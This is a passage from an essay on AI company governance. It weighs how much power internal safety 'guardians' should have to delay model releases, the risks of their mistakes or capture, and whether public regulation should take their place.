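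| Week 12 | The model has been on sale for six weeks | The order expires unless the guardian gives new reasons |

The middle column describes a bad case rather than a typical one. Zico Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when OpenAI's committee delayed models, so a respected committee may not need most of these measures. They would matter when a delay is long, expensive and hard to explain.

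These measures also wouldn't guarantee success. If managers released the model anyway, the guardian or a named outsider would have to ask a court for an emergency order. The court took three days to rule on such a request in the CBS case, and seven weeks to refuse one in the Ben & Jerry's case. Some researchers might leave in the meantime. A rival might release a similar model in week five, and the committee would then have to decide whether the rest of the delay was still worthwhile.

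### The case against stronger guardians

Every measure that helps a guardian enforce good decisions also helps it enforce bad ones. Staff, investors and partners may resist out of greed or because the guardian is wrong. If they lose all ability to resist, nobody can correct the guardian's mistakes.

Guardians will probably make mistakes. They answer to nobody, which is why Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Frazier describes choosing Anthropic's five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Part-time directors usually know less about a model than the people who built it. OpenAI's directors barely checked the allegations against Altman before acting on them.

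A guardian can also be captured. Founders may choose friendly trustees, a government may press for sympathetic ones, and a rival may offer a trustee a future job. Aprill worries about OpenAI's shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A captured guardian with strong powers would be worse than a weak one, since it could protect the company's managers from everybody else. On this view, the 2023 staff letter at OpenAI was a safeguard that worked when the formal ones had failed.

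Resistance to a guardian's decisions works better as a safeguard when it stops mostly bad ones. Suppose 70% of a guardian's interventions are right, and that a right one adds 50 units of value while a wrong one removes 50. If nobody can resist, the average value per attempted intervention is 20. If resistance stops 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, the average rises to 23. If it stops 90% of both, the average falls to 2.

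OpenAI's staff in 2023 were probably closer to the last case. Most hadn't seen the evidence, and nearly all had money at stake, so they might well have resisted a justified dismissal just as strongly. The people harmed by an unsafe model have no shares or vote, and they can't threaten to resign. This is the best argument for firmer guardians. An override vote among insiders doesn't solve the problem, because most of the voters gain from the company's growth.

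Given these numbers, published reasons, outside reviews and a hearing for managers should probably be adopted first. They make resistance better informed, so they help whether or not the guardian is right. Restrictions on hiring only make resistance harder, so they need stronger safeguards, such as a short time limit.

A guardian's power should also depend on how easily somebody can undo its mistakes. A mistaken three-month delay costs money, but the company can release the model afterwards. Nobody can recall weights once they have spread. A guardian could therefore have firm powers over delays and transfers of weights, and weaker ones over who runs the company. If the guardian goes wrong, a court or an attorney general would be a better judge of whether to remove it than managers who want to launch a product. But courts are slow, and a foolish guardian could do a company a lot of harm before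 one acted.

### Leaving it to public regulation

*Amoral Drift* concludes that if citizens think AI seriously threatens society, they "should not leave it to private ordering to solve the problem". It cites the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who compares AI safety with the special controls on nuclear weapons and biohazards. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, similarly argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

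Competition is the main reason, since a guardian can restrain only its own company. In the delay example, suppose a rival's equally flawed model would do half the harm anyway. The delay would then prevent only half as much harm, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were above 7.5%. A law that delayed both models would bring the threshold for each company back to about 3.75%.

The developers say much the same. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down alone. OpenAI does promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, though *Not For Private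 Gain* found little sign of how OpenAI would carry this out.

Regulation has its own weaknesses. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology. California can already penalise a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI responded in May 2026 by publishing a second framework for legal purposes, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the original. Under the second framework, for example, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the original commits it to working with outside testers. A regulator would also depend on the company for much of its information, as guardians do, and could lose its funding or independence after an election.

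Guardians can act within days on something they learned inside the company, which regulators will find hard to match. A law could make use of this by requiring every large developer to have a guardian with its own staff and the power to delay a release, and by letting a regulator enforce the guardian's orders. No company would then lose business to a rival merely because it had a guardian. It could still lose business because its guardian was stricter, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum standard for what every guardian must stop.
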